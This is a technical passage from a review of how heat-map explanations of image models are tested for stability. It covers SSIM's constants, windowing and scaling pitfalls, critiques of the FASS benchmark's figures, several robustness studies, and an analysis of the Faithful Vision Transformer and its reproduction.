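Raw attention weights are tiny compared with *L* = 1. Over 196 patches they average about 0.005, and a typical standard deviation might be 0.002. Suppose two such maps have nothing to do with each other. Their averages are nearly equal, so the luminance term is close to 1, and their covariance is about 0. The rest of the formula gives

$$\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+C_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2} = \frac{0 + 0.0009}{0.000004+0.000004+0.0009} \approx 0.991$$

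The constant is more than 100 times as large as the two variances together, so the score hardly depends on the maps. Replacing one map with its exact inverse would lower the score only to 0.982, and replacing it with a flat map would raise it to 0.996. Sriram and Conati's cutoff would count the two unrelated maps as similar.

If the tester rescales the same maps to a standard deviation of 0.2, the variances add up to 0.08 and the score falls to 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01, even though the maps are as unrelated as before.

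Setting *L* to the actual range of the weights has nearly the same effect as stretching the maps. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) explains that multiplying both images and *L* by the same factor leaves SSIM unchanged, but adding a constant to both images changes the luminance term. It also warns that a large *L* pushes scores toward 1 and makes them uninformative.

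Software packages choose *L* differently when the user doesn't specify it. According to the documentation of scikit-image's *skimage.metrics*, the package guesses a range of 2 for decimal numbers, because it allows for values from −1 to 1. The default in ITK's *StructuralSimilarityImageFilter* is 1, with advice to enter the actual range instead. The function in Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)* subtracts the lowest value in the data from the highest. If the raw weights run from 0.001 to 0.012, the two unrelated maps score as follows:

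| Package | *L* | *C*₂ | Score of two unrelated maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-image | 2 | 0.0036 | 0.998 |
| ITK | 1 | 0.0009 | 0.991 |
| Lightning AI | 0.011 | 0.00000011 | 0.013 |

The problem is worse for maps that sum to 1 over pixels instead of patches, as Dombrowski and colleagues' maps did. At 224 by 224 pixels, the average value is 0.00002, and with *L* = 1 almost any two such maps would score 1 to several decimal places. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sets *L* to the difference between the largest and smallest values a pixel in the explanation can have. This avoids the problem if those values are taken from the maps themselves.

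Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, found the same effect in climate simulations. SSIM was 0.85 between a plot of surface temperatures and its inverse, and 0.90 between the original plot and one showing the average temperature everywhere. For rainfall, which has many values close to zero, lowering the factor 0.03 to 10⁻⁸ cut the score of one pair from 0.99 to 0.75. To fix this, they rescale the data to run from 0 to 1, sort it into 256 levels and set both constants to 10⁻⁸. The inverted temperatures then scored −0.70 and the constant ones 0.0002.

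Very small constants bring back the instability that the constants were meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues found that an earlier version of the index, without constants, predicted viewers' ratings poorly, and they attributed this to nearly flat regions.

### Noise and the lowest scores

The expression behind both calculations also appears in Theorem 1 of *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The theorem takes the averages of two maps within a window as given and assumes that their covariance is not negative. The expected absolute value of SSIM is then lowest when the covariance is zero, and this minimum is at most

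$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

The covariance appears only in the numerator 2*σ<sub>AB</sub>* + *C*₂, which is smallest when *σ<sub>AB</sub>* = 0. The luminance term can't exceed 1, because 2*μ<sub>A</sub>μ<sub>B</sub>* is never larger than *μ<sub>A</sub>*² + *μ<sub>B</sub>*². Random noise has zero covariance with everything else, so a method that returned random noise would get the lowest scores.

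This is a serious flaw in tests where low similarity counts as good. In a weight-randomization check, for example, a map is supposed to change when the tester scrambles the model's weights. A noisy map changes whether or not it reflects the model, so it passes easily. The paper that proves the theorem concludes that such a check can show whether randomization has an effect but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

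In the small-noise test, high similarity counts as good, so the bias is reversed. Suppose half of a map's variance comes from a broad, steady pattern and half from fine detail that changes with every noise draw. Ignoring the constants, SSIM is about 0.5. Averaging the map over blocks of 2 by 2 patches cuts the variance of independent fine detail to a quarter and leaves the broad pattern mostly intact, which raises the score to 0.8. The blurred map contains no new information about the model. If the fine detail correctly reflected the model's erratic behavior, blurring also made the map less faithful.

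A tester can also use the bound as a baseline by computing it for each window and averaging the results. The average is roughly the score that unrelated maps with the same variances would get. An SSIM of 0.99 means much more when this baseline is 0.01 than when it is 0.98, where unrelated maps would score almost as high.

### Scaling and outliers

Min–max scaling brings the maps into the range used for SSIM. The tester can scale each map separately or scale both jointly, using the lowest and highest values across the pair. In the previous section, noise halved the contrast of the five-patch map. Separate scaling makes the two maps identical, so SSIM is 1. Joint scaling preserves the loss of contrast and gives 0.80. Separate scaling can also lower the score if noise changes the brightest patch.

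A single outlier can undo the benefit of either kind of scaling. In the earlier sink map, one patch received half of the attention, and the other 195 weights had a standard deviation of 0.002. Dividing the map by its range of about 0.5 raises that standard deviation only to 0.004. If a tester then shuffles those 195 weights, windows away from the sink still score about 0.97 with *L* = 1, and windows centered near the sink score close to 1 because the sink dominates them. Setting *L* to the range of the data doesn't help, because the sink determines that range too.

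*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* criticizes scaling by the maximum for a related reason. The maximum summarizes a map poorly because it depends on one extreme value and varies a lot from sample to sample. To compare maps rather than display them, the paper divides each map by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared value. The sink map's root mean square is about 0.036. If the maps are scaled this way and the constants stay at their values for *L* = 1, shuffled windows away from the sink would score about 0.13. With Baker and colleagues' constants and min–max scaling, they would score close to 0.

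### Windows, enlargement and colors

An 11 by 11 window is small in a photograph but covers most of a 14 by 14 attention map. Wang and colleagues' program skips positions where the window would extend beyond the edge, which leaves only 16 positions, all in the middle. Because the window gives more weight to its center, the two outermost rings of patches, nearly half of the map, receive about 1% of the total weight. Attention could therefore shift between patches near the border with almost no effect on the score.

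After the maps are enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels with nearest-neighbor interpolation, the window is smaller than a patch. About 15% of window positions lie entirely inside one patch, where each map has a single value and the contrast and structure terms equal 1 whatever those values are. Nearly half of the positions straddle exactly two patches. Each map then has only two values in the window, so, ignoring the constants in the formula, the structure term is 1 if the same side is brighter in both maps and −1 otherwise.

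Smoother enlargement, such as bilinear interpolation, creates a different problem, because it can raise the SSIM between two attention maps without making their patterns more alike. *Understanding SSIM* demonstrates the effect by comparing a dark-to-light gradient with its mirror image. The two patterns are opposites at every size, yet the structure term was −0.90 at 16 by 16 pixels, −0.10 at 64 by 64 and 0.86 at 256 by 256. In the largest version, brightness changes so slowly that there is hardly any variance inside a window, so the constant in the structure term pulls the score toward 1.

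A tester should compute SSIM from the weights, not from colored heat maps. When Baker and colleagues plotted the same pair of rainfall datasets with a different palette, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.88. Many programs convert colors to gray before computing SSIM, which can give different colors the same shade. In a common palette that runs from dark blue through green and yellow to dark red, both the lowest and the highest weights become dark gray. If the heat maps are overlaid on the photograph, the photograph appears in both images and raises the score.

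Even with the same maps and the same *L*, two programs can give different SSIM scores. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared widely used versions, which differed in whether they used Gaussian or rectangular windows, whether they shrank large images first, and how they treated the borders. Scikit-image uses a rectangular window by default. To match Wang and colleagues, a user has to turn on Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of 1.5, turn off the sample correction for covariance and specify the data range.

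### A map shifted by one patch

*Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) describes SSIM as highly sensitive to small misalignments, and its method aligns brain images before scoring them. In a stability test, alignment would remove the change the tester wants to measure. How much a shift lowers the score depends on the map and the size at which the tester scores it.

Suppose an object covers 4 by 4 patches in the center of a 14 by 14 map, with a value of 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Noise moves the whole object one patch to the right. With *L* = 1 and Wang and colleagues' window, the scores are:

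| Size of the maps | Pearson correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 224 by 224, nearest-neighbor | 0.73 | 0.92 |

On the original grid, every window contains part of the object, so the shift affects every window. On the enlarged grid, more than 90% of the windows are the same in both maps, and most of those contain only empty background. For the same shift, SSIM is therefore lower than *r* on the original grid and much higher than *r* on the enlarged one.

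A small shift lowers Pearson correlation and SSIM most when the pattern is fine. For example, a checkerboard shifted by one square becomes its inverse, so *r* is −1 and SSIM on the original grid is −0.996.

### When SSIM and r disagree

A high SSIM with a low *r* usually comes from the constants or from empty background. An easy way to check for the first cause is to compute the baseline from Theorem 1 or repeat the calculation with a smaller *L*. Empty background can keep the average SSIM high even when what the map highlights changes completely. If a map's only bright patch moves to a distant part of the image, *r* is −0.005, but after nearest-neighbor enlargement only about 3% of the windows overlap the old or the new position, so the average SSIM is at least 0.97. A plot of SSIM window by window would show the change as two dark spots.

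A high *r* with a low SSIM can mean that brightness or contrast changed while the overall pattern stayed the same. For example, a Grad-CAM map may be exactly 0 over most of the image. If noise raises that background to 0.05 and leaves the peak at 1, with all other values in proportion, the new values are a linear function of the old ones, so *r* is 1. In the background windows, however, the luminance term is 0.0001/0.0026, or about 0.04. If these make up 80% of the windows, SSIM is below 0.25. Computing SSIM's three terms separately shows the cause, because only the luminance term is low in the background windows.

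The same combination can also mean that the fine detail changed while the broad pattern survived. If the broad pattern has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the detail one of 0.05, replacing all the detail with unrelated detail leaves *r* at 0.94. In windows where the broad pattern is nearly constant, SSIM depends on the detail alone and is about 0.15. This loss matters if someone is using the map to look for a small lesion, but not if they only want to know which half of an X-ray the model attended to.

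Little direct evidence shows which measure suits heat maps better. Huang and colleagues compared SSIM, Pearson correlation (*r*) and mean squared error on attribution maps for three example images, and judged that *r* reflected the visible differences most accurately and SSIM least accurately. Their comparison is the main reason to trust *r* over SSIM when the two conflict, though three images are weak evidence for a general rule.

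## Scores found in published studies

Published stability scores for heat maps range from almost 0 to almost 1, and much of that spread comes from the choice of map, noise and score. The largest set of measurements is the FASS benchmark, for which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar computed about 6.4 million explanations (*Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, 2026).

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

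FASS covers four explanation methods: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which is similar to integrated gradients but averages over random samples. None of the four produces an attention map. The methods are applied to three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), using roughly 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes).

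Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar made five separate changes to each image: rotating it by 15°, shifting it sideways by 20 pixels, making it 1.5 times as bright, compressing it as a JPEG at quality 40, and adding Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 gray levels, which is too large for a small-noise test. They scored only the pairs in which the original and changed images had the same top class.

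Each pair gets an SSIM score, a Spearman rank correlation *ρ* and a score for the overlap between the sets *A* and *B* of the 100 highest values in the two maps. The composite score is their average:

$$\text{FASS} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\text{SSIM} + \frac{\rho + 1}{2} + \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}\right)$$

The second term rescales Spearman correlation to run from 0 to 1, so unrelated maps score 0.5. The third is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared values by the number that appear in either set. It is lower than the top-*k* overlap used earlier: if two maps share 48 of their top 100 values, the Jaccard index is 48/152, or about 0.32. These are the published averages for ImageNet, with Spearman correlation also converted back to its usual scale:

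| Method | SSIM | Spearman, rescaled | Spearman, usual scale | Top-100 Jaccard | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

On the rescaled measure, integrated gradients seem to preserve the order of the pixels moderately well, but a correlation of 0.21 is weak. The top 100 values cover at most 100 pixels, less than half of one 16-by-16-pixel patch, so Grad-CAM's Jaccard index could be low just because the peak of the map moved by a few pixels. LIME gives the same value to every pixel in a segment of about 500 pixels, so its top 100 depend partly on how the software breaks ties.

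Grad-CAM also had the highest composite score on CIFAR-10 (0.717) and COCO (0.671). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar nevertheless state that FASS measures stability, not faithfulness.

### Problems with the FASS results

The models' predictions on COCO and CIFAR-10 mean little. For COCO, the researchers gave each model a new final layer with 80 outputs and did not fine-tune it. For CIFAR-10, they enlarged the images from 32 to 224 pixels and kept the final layers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They argue that this does not affect the comparison because both images in a pair pass through the same layer. That argument is reasonable for comparing two maps, but an arbitrary prediction is a poor check on whether the model's decision has stayed the same.

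The retention rates contradict each other. The main paper gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet across all models and changes. Elsewhere, it lists the highest rate that any model reached on any dataset for each change: 88.1% for rotation, 0.6% for the shift, 9.0% for brightness, 94.4% for noise and 11.7% for JPEG compression. These maximums average about 41%, so if they are correct, the ImageNet average cannot be 63.3%.

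The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* gives the rates for each model, which resolve the contradiction:

| Dataset | Rotation | Noise | Shift, brightness and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 36–68% | 70–73% | all below 0.1% |
| COCO | 45–88% | 63–91% | below 0.1%, except JPEG on two models (11.7% and 0.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 21–45% | 12–29% | below 0.1%, except brightness (9.0%) and shift (0.6%) on one model |

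On ImageNet, the average is 55.3% for rotation and 71.2% for noise. The mean of these two is 63.3%, so the published figure leaves out the three changes that almost no prediction survived. With all five changes included, the average is about 25%.

The main paper's averages for each type of change seem to contain a different error. The paper gives 30.9% for rotation, but the rates in the supplement average 49%. Counting ImageNet as zero reproduces the lower number. The paper also states that each of its 240 combinations of dataset, model, method and change has at least 553 pairs. But 128 of them have rates below 0.1%, which on ImageNet would leave fewer than 40 of the 40,000 images.

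These near-zero rates seem more likely to come from a programming error than from models this fragile. Unrelated predictions spread evenly over COCO's 80 outputs would still agree 1.25% of the time. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the shift changes predictions because it exposes a black strip covering 9% of the image, but a 15° rotation blackens about 10%, and more than half of the rotated ImageNet images kept their class.

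The composite scores don't match either. In the supplement, Grad-CAM's scores on ImageNet average 0.81 over all models and changes, not 0.722. Under noise alone they average 0.878, so the three components must add up to about 2.63. Since SSIM and rescaled Spearman correlation can't exceed 1, the Jaccard index must be at least 0.63, about twice the published average of 0.314. If the supplement is right, the published average understates how stable Grad-CAM's highest values are under noise.

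The order of the methods is more dependable. Grad-CAM came first and LIME last for every model and dataset under both rotation and noise, the two changes that left enough pairs. The ImageNet scores for these changes rest on more than 14,000 pairs per model:

| Method | Noise, three convolutional networks | Noise, transformer | Rotation, three convolutional networks | Rotation, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
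| Grad-CAM | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Methods generally scored lower under rotation than under noise, but on CIFAR-10, noise lowered the scores of integrated gradients and GradientSHAP more than rotation did on all three convolutional networks. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests with additive noise alone overestimate stability. They also call the difference robust across all methods and datasets, which the CIFAR-10 results contradict.

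They also compared the maps without rotating them back. An object 80 pixels from the center moves about 21 pixels in a 15° rotation, and a map that correctly followed it would score lower. Part of the difference therefore comes from misalignment, which COSE's procedure avoids.

It is also unclear which layer of the transformer the researchers used for Grad-CAM. They specified only the last encoder block, and that block's output gives no usable patch gradients. They have released their code and the scores for each image, so others can check all of these points.

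### Medical images with natural corruption and attacks

FASS used only fixed changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues also searched for the most damaging changes. They tested eight explanation methods on four convolutional networks and two others on four transformers, using images of skin lesions, retinas and children's chests.

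Their attack starts from the original image and takes up to 100 gradient steps to lower the scores of the map's highest-ranked pixels. No pixel value may change by more than 2/255, and the search keeps only versions with the same predicted class. They attacked 100 images per method. They also lowered the contrast of all test images, compressed them as JPEGs or added speckle noise, which imitates sensor irregularities.

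They compared maps by SSIM, Euclidean distance and a new agreement score meant to tolerate small shifts. It averages each map over blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, rescales it to add up to 1 and compares the results *D<sub>a</sub>* and *D<sub>b</sub>* by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \text{JSD}(D_a \,\|\, D_b)$$

The table shows SSIM on the skin images for one convolutional network and one transformer. SmoothGrad averages gradients over many noisy copies of an image. AttnLRP adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to attention, and LibraGrad changes how gradients flow back through a transformer. Repetto and colleagues combined LibraGrad with Grad-CAM++.

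| Model and method | Lower contrast | JPEG | Speckle noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50, SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ViT, AttnLRP | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| ViT, LibraGrad | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Grad-CAM++ would pass most tests with natural corruption, but an invisible change chosen to mislead it cut its SSIM to 0.53. This agrees with the SAFARI results for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad's scores, 0.61 and 0.62, hardly depend on how the image is changed. They may mostly reflect the random noise that the method itself adds, which would make even two runs on the same image differ. Comparing two maps of the unchanged image would show how much this noise lowers the score.

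The attack degraded AttnLRP's maps less than a loss of contrast did. The maps may resist manipulation, or this search may have worked badly on them, in which case a stronger attack could still succeed.

The natural corruptions also changed many predictions. Speckle noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 91% to 73%, so the predicted class changed for at least 18% of the images. Repetto and colleagues averaged over all test images, so these scores reflect both changed predictions and unstable explanations. The scores for lower contrast are easier to interpret, because accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Even so, SSIM was 0.52 for integrated gradients and 0.36 for plain gradients.

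The three measures often ranked the methods differently. With speckle noise on the transformer, AttnLRP had the better SSIM (0.72 against 0.45) and a much smaller Euclidean distance (12 against 69), but LibraGrad had the better agreement score (0.80 against 0.55). Repetto and colleagues conclude that no single measure fully captures robustness. If AttnLRP's maps are mostly empty with a few bright pixels, as is typical of fine-grained methods, the empty background alone would raise their SSIM and keep the distance small.

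### Nine methods on CLIP

*Quantifying Explanation Sensitivity in CLIP* (Calixto, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, compared nine explanation methods on 5,285 photographs. Raw attention weights were one of the nine. CLIP is a model that learns to match images with captions, and the thesis used a version that processes images with a ViT-B/16.

Calixto computed the gradient of the match between image and caption, then changed the pixels in the direction that improved the match, by 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 or 32/255, so the noise was not random. Because the change did not target the attention map, the test is easier to pass than one that attacks the map directly.

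According to the abstract, raw self-attention showed considerable instability, but the scores are mixed. Self-attention had the highest SSIM of all nine methods, 0.877 at the smallest change and 0.868 at the largest. Attention rollout came second, with 0.731 and 0.705. Both were in the middle group on Spearman correlation. Self-attention's top-100 overlap was only 0.154 at the smallest change, but no method scored above 0.186. The overlap ranged from all 100 pixels for some images to almost none for others.

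Calixto's low opinion of self-attention is partly a judgment of plausibility, because the maps often highlighted areas unrelated to the caption. The thesis also suggests that static or low-resolution maps that don't respond to the particular image can get high SSIM scores.

Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method designed for CLIP, had the highest Spearman correlation (0.655 falling to 0.615) but one of the lower SSIM scores (0.56 falling to 0.52). Choosing by SSIM alone would favor self-attention instead.

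RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and records the effect on the output, incidentally provides a baseline for SSIM. Its maps before and after the change had a Spearman correlation below 0.01 and a top-100 overlap of about 0.002, the same overlap expected from two random sets of 100 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The maps were therefore practically unrelated, but their SSIM was still 0.386.

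The size of the change also had oddly little effect. Making it eight times larger lowered Grad-ECLIP's Spearman correlation by only 0.04, yet even the smallest change reduced the correlation to 0.655. Either the maps change abruptly below 4/255, or something else differed between the two images, such as how the code prepared them. Running the test with a change of zero would distinguish these explanations.

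### How applied papers use the scores

Studies that compute both Pearson correlation and SSIM on the same attention maps under small random noise appear to be rare. The closest case is *Explainable multi-modal deep learning for transparent cancer diagnosis* (Dash, Bewoor and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that combines medical scans with clinical data such as age and tumor stage. The researchers evaluated it on 3,842 images from 2,917 patients. The system uses Grad-CAM++ to explain how it used the scans and SHAP to explain how it used the clinical data. SHAP divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it.

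Dash and colleagues added Gaussian noise and small spatial transformations to the inputs. They compared the Grad-CAM++ maps by SSIM and the SHAP values by Pearson correlation, so one score can't be used to check the other. They don't give the noise level or any scores. They report "high structural similarity" and "strong correlation stability," and a table lists the explanations for three types of cancer as "Stable."

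The researchers conclude from these results and a separate masking test, also reported without numbers, that the explanations reliably reflect the model's internal decision logic. Only the masking test, not the stability scores, is relevant to that claim. Readers also can't assess the word "high" without the SSIM score and the data range.

*A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* varied the strength of the two dyes in tissue images by 10% and 15%. The average Pearson correlation of the Grad-CAM maps was 0.86 for a Swin transformer and 0.71 for ResNet-50. From these scores, the paper infers that the transformer consistently locates core pathological structures, but they only measure how similar each map is to another map from the same model.

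In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, the correlation between Grad-CAM maps of clean and corrupted images stayed above 0.90 under mild corruption and fell as the corruption increased. The study likewise takes this as a sign that the explanations remain reliable at low noise. Map stability also closely followed the model's confidence, which suggests that the model's robustness accounts for much of the score.

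Some papers are more careful about interpreting their scores. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* averages rescaled Spearman correlations over six mild image changes, including brightness, blur and JPEG compression. Its authors had no verified lesion outlines for the audited images, so they interpret the score only as robustness to those changes. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a detector of AI-generated photographs in product reviews. They warn that a smooth, reproducible map may be unrelated to what the model responds to, and require a separate deletion test.

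A low average can also be misleading. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, one model's Grad-CAM maps had the highest median stability, a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but some scores were near zero. Most of these came from images labeled "None," for which Grad-CAM returned a map of zeros, so any small value in the second map made the similarity drop to near zero. These failures barely affect the median, but they lower the mean just as ordinary instability would.

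### Patterns across the studies

Coarse maps tend to score higher. Grad-CAM on a standard convolutional network starts as a 7 by 7 grid, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this grid absorbs local disturbances. Enlarging the grid can also raise structural similarity. If neighboring cells differ by 0.2 and the software blends them over 32 pixels, the variance inside an 11-pixel window is about 0.0004. If one map gets brighter from left to right in that window and the other from top to bottom, their covariance is zero, but with *L* = 1 the product of the contrast and structure terms is still 0.0009/0.0017, or about 0.54.

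Smoothing inside the model can have a similar effect. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made gradient maps more stable when the input changed, but could make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output. Adding a Gaussian blur to the network's internal feature maps restored that stability.

For transformers, Grad-CAM's advantage over other methods can disappear. *AtomEx* (2026) added noise to photographs of beagles and school buses and measured how much of the highlighted region stayed the same, as a Jaccard index. At a noise level of 0.02, all 43 beagle images kept their class, and so did all 49 bus images:

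| Method | Beagle, noise 0.02 | Beagle, noise 0.05 | School bus, noise 0.02 | School bus, noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Rollout's lead is unsurprising because it averages attention across heads and multiplies it across layers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) also found rollout very stable on ViT-B/16, with a max-sensitivity of 0.090, but described rollout's maps as nearly flat. AtomEx tested only two classes, so its numbers are less certain than its ranking, which is the same in all four columns.

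The choice of method usually affects the scores more than the choice of model. On CLIP alone, average SSIM ranged from 0.386 for RISE to 0.877 for self-attention. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report a difference of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, about twice the largest difference between models for a single method (0.09).

Those averages hide differences between architectures, and a method's score on one architecture is a poor guide to its score on another. Under noise on ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 0.61 on ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.77 on the transformer, where they differed from Grad-CAM by only 0.05. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found a far larger effect for Grad-CAM++, whose max-sensitivity was 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. On a Swin transformer, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

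Additive noise is often a mild test. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) ranked the patches in 128 bird photographs before and after adding Gaussian noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.005 after preprocessing, or about 0.3 gray levels with the usual ImageNet scaling. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.995 and a top-20 overlap of 97%.

Cropping the photographs to 90% of their width and height lowered the correlation to 0.66 and the overlap to 63%. After the researchers matched each patch with its original position, the values rose to 0.78 and 69%, so misalignment explained only part of the drop. The crop changes the image much more than the noise does, and it removes part of it. The comparison shows that a score of 0.995 under noise implies little about ordinary changes in framing, but it doesn't show that additive noise of every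 size is mild.

Which method looks best often depends on which score is reported. In the ImageNet averages from FASS, LIME's SSIM is half that of GradientSHAP, but its Spearman correlation and top-100 Jaccard index are slightly higher.

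## Why a stable map need not be a faithful one

If a test avoids all the measurement problems described so far and a map hardly changes under noise, this counts in the map's favor under the prediction assumption. When a model gives a chest X-ray and a slightly noisy copy the same diagnosis with the same confidence, a map that shifts from the lung to the collarbone is probably wrong about at least one of the images. Hu and colleagues add that unstable maps make a model's reasoning harder to understand and are unreliable as diagnostic tools. They made stability central to their formal definition of a Faithful Vision Transformer.

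### The Faithful Vision Transformer

Write *f(x)* for the attention vector that a model computes for an image *x*, and *y(x)* for the class probabilities it derives from that vector. Under the definition, the model is faithful if every image *x* and every altered copy *x′* within a distance *R* satisfy two conditions:

$$V_k\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \ge \beta, \qquad D\big(y(x), y(x')\big) \le \gamma$$

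Here *V<sub>k</sub>* is the top-*k* overlap and *D* is the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If *k* = 20 and *β* = 0.9, at least 18 of the 20 brightest patches must stay the same. The second condition is needed because the overlap ignores the size of the weights. Hu and colleagues give the example of (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 2), which rank their entries in the same order but could lead to very different predictions.

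Neither condition compares the map with what the model used. A model that ignored its input and always produced the same attention vector and the same answer would satisfy both. Hu and colleagues write that an explanation should also respond to changes in important patches, but their definition doesn't require it. They rely instead on the claim that self-attention is already complete, which they don't test. In earlier work on text, SEAT (stable and explainable attention), the same researchers showed that slight changes to word vectors can drastically change the attention weights.

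Denoised diffusion smoothing is a procedure for making an existing model meet the definition. It adds Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones), and passes the result to the transformer. The default noise has a standard deviation *σ* of 8/255, and the diffusion model removes it in 45 steps.

The mathematical guarantee depends on how hard it is to tell two noisy images apart. With *z* for the noise,

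$$D_\alpha(x + z \,\|\, x' + z) = \frac{\alpha\,\|x - x'\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where *α* is a parameter of the Rényi divergence. More noise makes the two images harder to distinguish, and no later processing can make them easier to distinguish. With enough noise, neither the attention vector nor the prediction can differ much between them. But this argument holds for any map. A program that traced the edges in the denoised image, with no connection to the classifier, would get the same kind of guarantee.

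The guarantee also doesn't cover the paper's own experiments, so any robustness they show is an empirical finding. In those experiments, an attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. For such changes, the theorem requires *σ*² to be at least *dαR*²/(2*γ*), where *d* is the number of values in the image. If *σ* and *R* are both 8/255, *d* is 150,528 and *α* is 2, then *γ* must be at least 150,528. To rule out a change of class for an image whose two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, *γ* would have to be below 0.041.

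### The experiments and their reproduction

Hu and colleagues attacked images and compared the resulting maps with outlines of the objects. Kurek and colleagues repeated the ImageNet part of the experiment. The table shows results for a standard vision transformer under attack. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map correctly assigns to the object or the background. Overlap is the area the map and the outline share, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over object and background.

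| Map | Pixel accuracy, original | Pixel accuracy, reproduction | Overlap, original | Overlap, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Attention rollout | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
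| The same with smoothing | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Smoothing helped in both studies, and Kurek and colleagues report that their results broadly agree with the original. They also noticed an almost perfect pattern in the original numbers. In the columns above, each unsmoothed method scores exactly 0.02 higher than the previous one. The second model scores 0.01 higher than the first throughout, and the third scores another 0.01 higher. Only two cells in the full table, which covers three datasets, break the pattern. Measurements are rarely this regular, so the reproduction is the better evidence.

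In the reproduction, smoothing didn't help every map. On DeiT, another vision transformer, pixel accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.79 for Chefer and colleagues' method, fell from 0.66 to 0.60 for raw attention, and barely changed for rollout. Smoothing also lengthened a run from about one hour to ten.

Comparing a map with an object's outline measures plausibility, because the outline shows where the object is, not what the model used. Both studies also ran the pixel-masking test that Chefer and colleagues had used, which does bear on faithfulness. Hu and colleagues masked the highest-scoring pixels first and measured an area under the accuracy curve of 15.29 for their full method and 38.13 without smoothing or denoising (lower is better). Kurek and colleagues found the same ranking of methods on a sample of 4,000 images.

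This is evidence that the maps improved. Denoising may have produced part of the gain by undoing the attack's damage, but that can't explain all of it, because Hu and colleagues report an advantage even without an attack. Averaging over noise may itself produce better maps, as Yeh and colleagues found for moderate smoothing. The evidence of faithfulness came from the masking test, and the maps would have met the definition even without that evidence.

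The reproduction also found problems in the mathematics. One theorem states that the top class can't change as long as *γ* is no larger than a certain limit, but this fails when *γ* equals the limit. For example, when the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and *α* = 2, the limit is 0.0408. An altered image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 is exactly at that limit, and its two classes are tied. Requiring *γ* to be strictly below the limit fixes the theorem.

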